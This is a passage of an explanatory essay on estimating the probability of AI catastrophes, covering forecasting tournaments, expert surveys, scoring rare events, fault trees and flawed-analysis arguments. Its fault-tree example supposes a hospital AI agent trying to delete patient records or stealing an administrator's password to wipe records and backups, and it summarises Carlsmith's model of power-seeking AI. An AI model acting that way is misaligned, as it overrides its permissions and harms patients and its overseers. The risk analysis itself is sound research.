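By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Experts and superforecasters had been almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Individuals in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

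The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. On four tests of AI ability, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, while the superforecasters had given them 9.7%. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

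If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving faster than most people expected, so together they favour the experts by perhaps 3 to 1, little more than one result would alone. Forecasting how fast AI improves is also different from forecasting whether it causes a disaster. Across the tournament, people's short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risk, so these results give little help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

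### A newer survey with higher numbers

Experts gave much higher probabilities in a survey from late 2025, partly because it used a lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The survey had three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them.

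For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%. With sensible and affordable precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and every risk stayed above 5%.

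These are averages, which can hide disagreement. An average of 21.5% could mean that everyone answered 21.5%, or that a fifth of the experts were nearly certain and the rest saw almost no risk. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale. The averages also can't be added. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same event.

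Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and people who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it. The categories also cover much more than sudden failures of deployed systems, including deliberate attacks and slow changes such as rising inequality. Even if the 21.5% figure were right, it would not be a forecast of how often AI systems fail without warning.

Saeri and colleagues note that earlier tournaments gave probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those forecasts were for catastrophes with 800 million deaths. Both sets of numbers could be right: if the number of deaths followed a power law with α of about 0.6, a 21.5% chance of a million deaths would imply roughly a 0.4% chance of 800 million. They can't be compared closely, though, because the newer survey also counted purely financial disasters.

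### Why small probabilities are hard to score

One question from the 2022 tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91).

A forecaster therefore needs many questions to show that one small probability is better than another. Suppose events of a certain kind really happen 1% of the time. Anna always forecasts 1% and Ben always forecasts 0.1%. Each event multiplies the odds in Anna's favour by 10, and each non-event multiplies them by 0.99/0.999. The average change in the logarithm of the odds is

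0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.0141

Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3.0, so the evidence takes 3.0/0.0141, or about 210, independent questions to reach that level on average. Even then, chance can easily produce a different result:

| Events among 210 questions | Probability | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | Ben, by 7 to 1 |
| 1 | 26% | Anna, by 1.5 to 1 |
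| 2 | 27% | Anna, by 15 to 1 |
| 3 or more | 35% | Anna, by at least 150 to 1 |

A scorer would need about 2.1 million questions to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in ten million. Nobody will ever ask that many independent questions about AI catastrophes, and the outcome of a forecast for 2100 will come too late to help anyone now. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe ordinary forecasting tournaments as badly suited to such risks because feedback is slow and good short-run substitutes are hard to find.

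Some participants in the 2022 tournament forecast an extinction risk of exactly zero. Most of them were superforecasters, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*. A forecast of zero scores almost no better than a forecast of 0.1% if the event doesn't happen, but if it does happen, no amount of later success could make up for the error.

The Forecasting Research Institute has used conditional trees to try to find questions that resolve sooner and bear on the long-run risk. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, but 11% if a certain warning event happens by 2030 and 1% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent if the forecaster gives the warning event a 10% chance, since 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%. In 2030 others could see whether the event had happened and update accordingly, but they still couldn't check the 11% estimate that links the warning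 to the catastrophe.

### Biases in judging small probabilities

The way a question is asked can change the answer enormously. For the tournament project, researchers surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people from the same sample examples of small probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

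Neither answer deserves much weight. Percentages encourage people to pick a number between 1 and 99, while the examples may have led them to pick much smaller ones. Wording may affect experts and superforecasters less, because they probably have firmer views and more practice with probabilities. But the tournament did not test how much less, and even a hundredth of the effect on the public would change their estimates by a factor of 6,000.

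In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate rare but memorable causes of death, such as tornadoes, and underestimate common ones, such as strokes. Learning from experience can produce the opposite error. In a 2004 study by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, people who learned the odds of a gamble by trying it tended to act as though rare outcomes were less likely than they were, and many had never seen the rare outcome. If an outcome has a 1% chance on each try, about 60% of people who try 50 times will never see it, so an operator who has used an AI agent for months without trouble may become too confident.

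People tend to estimate a higher total probability for a risk when they judge its parts separately. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%, but separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes added up to 73%. Asking about 24 AI risks separately could inflate estimates of their combined probability in the same way.

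### Starting from similar cases

A forecaster can avoid some of these biases by first counting how often the event occurred in a reference class, a set of similar past cases. For rare catastrophes, this estimate depends mostly on which cases the forecaster considers similar.

Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years without a catastrophe. With the flat prior described earlier, that record gives a 20% chance of at least one in the next year. A forecaster who considered all software instead of only chatbots would have about 75 years of records. These include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after faulty sensor data caused automatic flight controls to push the planes' noses down. Two events in 75 years is about 2.7% a year. Another forecaster might blame the sensors, pilot training or the company instead of the software, and count no events.

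An advantage of reference classes is that their rates include past accidents that surprised everyone, and so make some allowance for failures nobody has imagined. The Good–Turing method makes a similar allowance for new kinds of failure. But both assume that surprises will occur at about the same rate as in the past, which is doubtful for AI agents with abilities that no earlier software had.

The success of simple rules in the 2022 tournament is weak support for using base rates. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no catastrophe will likewise score well until a catastrophe occurs.

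### Fault trees and chains of events

Engineers often calculate the risk of an accident that has never happened from the failure rates of the system's parts. To build a fault tree, they start with the accident and work backwards to the events that could cause it. If several events must all happen, they multiply the probabilities, using conditional probabilities where the events are dependent. If any one of several rare events is enough, they add the probabilities.

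Suppose an AI agent at a hospital has a 1-in-1,000 chance of trying to delete the patient records in a given year. The permission check has a 1-in-100 chance of failing to stop it, and the backup has a 1-in-100 chance of being unusable. If these three events are independent, the chance of permanently losing the records is 1 in 10 million a year.

Suppose there is also a 1-in-100,000 chance that the agent obtains an administrator's password and deletes both the records and the backup. The total risk is then about 1.01 × 10^-5, or about 100 times as high. An engineer who had not thought of the stolen password would have missed 99% of the risk, even though every number in the tree was correct.

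People are bad at noticing what is missing from a list of possible causes of failure. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with a branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full tree assigned about 8% of cases to that branch. Another group saw the tree with several major branches removed. They should have assigned about 47% of cases to "all other problems", since it now covered the missing branches, but they assigned only 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice most of what was missing.

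Reactor accidents provide a rare check on a fault-tree forecast. An American study in 1975 estimated that a reactor would melt its core about once in 20,000 years of operation. Commercial reactors worldwide have since run for very roughly that long, with three major accidents involving melted cores: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the estimate were right, about one such accident would be expected in that time, and the chance of three or more would be about 8%, so this is only mild evidence against the estimate. The comparison is also loose, because the study covered two American designs. At Fukushima, three reactors melted down after one tsunami cut off their power, which shows how a shared cause can defeat several safeguards at once.

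Forecasters use a similar method for less mechanical risks by splitting an event into stages. In 2022 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps, including whether people can build such systems and whether they have strong reasons to do so. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

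Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The method makes disagreement easier to locate, since a critic can accept five numbers and dispute the sixth. But small errors in the same direction compound. If all six numbers are 20% too low, the product is about a quarter of what it should be. A chain also covers only one route to disaster, so any route the forecaster hasn't thought of gets a probability of zero.

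### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method for giving more weight to experts who know the limits of their knowledge. Before the main questions, each expert answers calibration questions whose answers the organiser knows but the expert doesn't. For each one, the expert gives a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with a 50% chance and a high value with a 95% chance.

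With 20 calibration questions, the truth should fall once below an expert's range, once above it, and nine times in each half of it. An expert with exactly this pattern gets a calibration score of 1. The score is the probability, calculated with a standard approximation, that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. If the truth fell outside an expert's ranges on half the questions, five times on each side, the score would be about 0.00014.

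Each expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, and experts below a minimum score can be given no weight. An expert therefore can't earn a high weight by giving ranges so wide that they always contain the answer. In 2008, Robert Clemen questioned whether the weights improve forecasts on questions that weren't used to set them. In later tests by Abigail Colson and Cooke, the weighted forecasts mostly did better than a plain average.

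Good calibration questions have to resemble the real question, which is hard to achieve for rare catastrophes. Experts could estimate how many harmful answers a model gave last month, but giving well-calibrated 90% ranges would be weak evidence that they can judge a one-in-a-million risk. Similarly, short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament was not correlated with any particular view of long-run risk, so weighting participants by that accuracy would probably not have settled the disagreement about AI.

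Weighting the experts' answers also can't account for a failure that nobody asks about. An organiser could ask for the total risk from all causes, which at least invites experts to allow for unknown ones. But they would still have to judge what might be missing, and the people looking at the car did that badly.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Even a careful calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that for very small risks, the chance of a mistake can matter far more than the calculated number. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the analysis is sound. Then

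P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 10^-9. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and if it is, the risk is also 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is

10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6

The answer, about 10^-6, is a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. It would still be about 10^-6 if the report had calculated 10^-40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who put the probability that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would cause a black-hole disaster below 10^-40, and objects that such a number is much smaller than the chance that the estimate is wrong. The same objection applies to the Alignment Research Center's figure of 10^-40 for 20 features that are assumed to be independent.

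If anything, 1 in 1,000 seems too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

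A forecast can have flaws in its underlying theory, in the model built from that theory, or in the arithmetic. When AI failures are forecast from near-failures, extreme value theory is solid and a second team can check the arithmetic. The model is the weak point, because it assumes that test queries represent real use and that every important failure mode has shown some sign in the test. If the developer is 90% confident in those assumptions, better arithmetic cannot bring the chance of a flaw below 10%.

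### Objections to the argument

If a risk calculation is flawed, the true risk could be lower or higher than the calculated one. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks. But when the calculated risk is 10^-9, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher, so doubt about the calculation usually raises the estimate.

A value for P(X | not A), the risk if the analysis is flawed, is much harder to justify. In the example, lowering it from 10^-3 to 10^-6 reduces the overall risk to 2 × 10^-9, only twice the reported figure. Setting it to 1 raises the overall risk to 10^-3 and gives the worst-case formula that Bishop and colleagues derived for software. The argument therefore shows why the reported figure is not enough, but getting a better one requires a further judgement about P(X | not A). A sensible choice might be the risk someone would have estimated from similar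 cases before seeing the analysis.

The paper's best example of a flawed safety analysis is a report on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. The collider ran for five years on the basis of this report, which put one risk of destroying the Earth below 2 × 10^-9 a year. The report relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth. But if they had, nobody would be here to notice, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. When Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this, they got a lower upper limit, 10^-12. The risk was apparently no higher than the report had claimed, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean there is much danger.

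Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a related worry, Pascal's mugging, that anyone could block any action by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. It answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. That reply depends on the quality of the surveys and arguments behind those probabilities, and it doesn't help with a failure mode that someone puts at one in a billion.

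Ord and colleagues also allow for a mistake in their own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the reported risk of 10^-9 at face value, and a 10% chance that they are right and the risk is 10^-6. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, or about 10^-7, which is still a hundred times the reported risk.

Independent arguments can reduce the risk that flawed analysis adds to an estimate. If two analyses each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the risk of catastrophe is still 1 in 1,000 when both are flawed, mistakes would add only 10^-9 to the estimate. An AI developer could try combining a calculated failure rate, a trial release and a monitor that runs on a different model. But if all three rely on users continuing to behave as they did during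 the trial, a change in user behavior could undermine all three.
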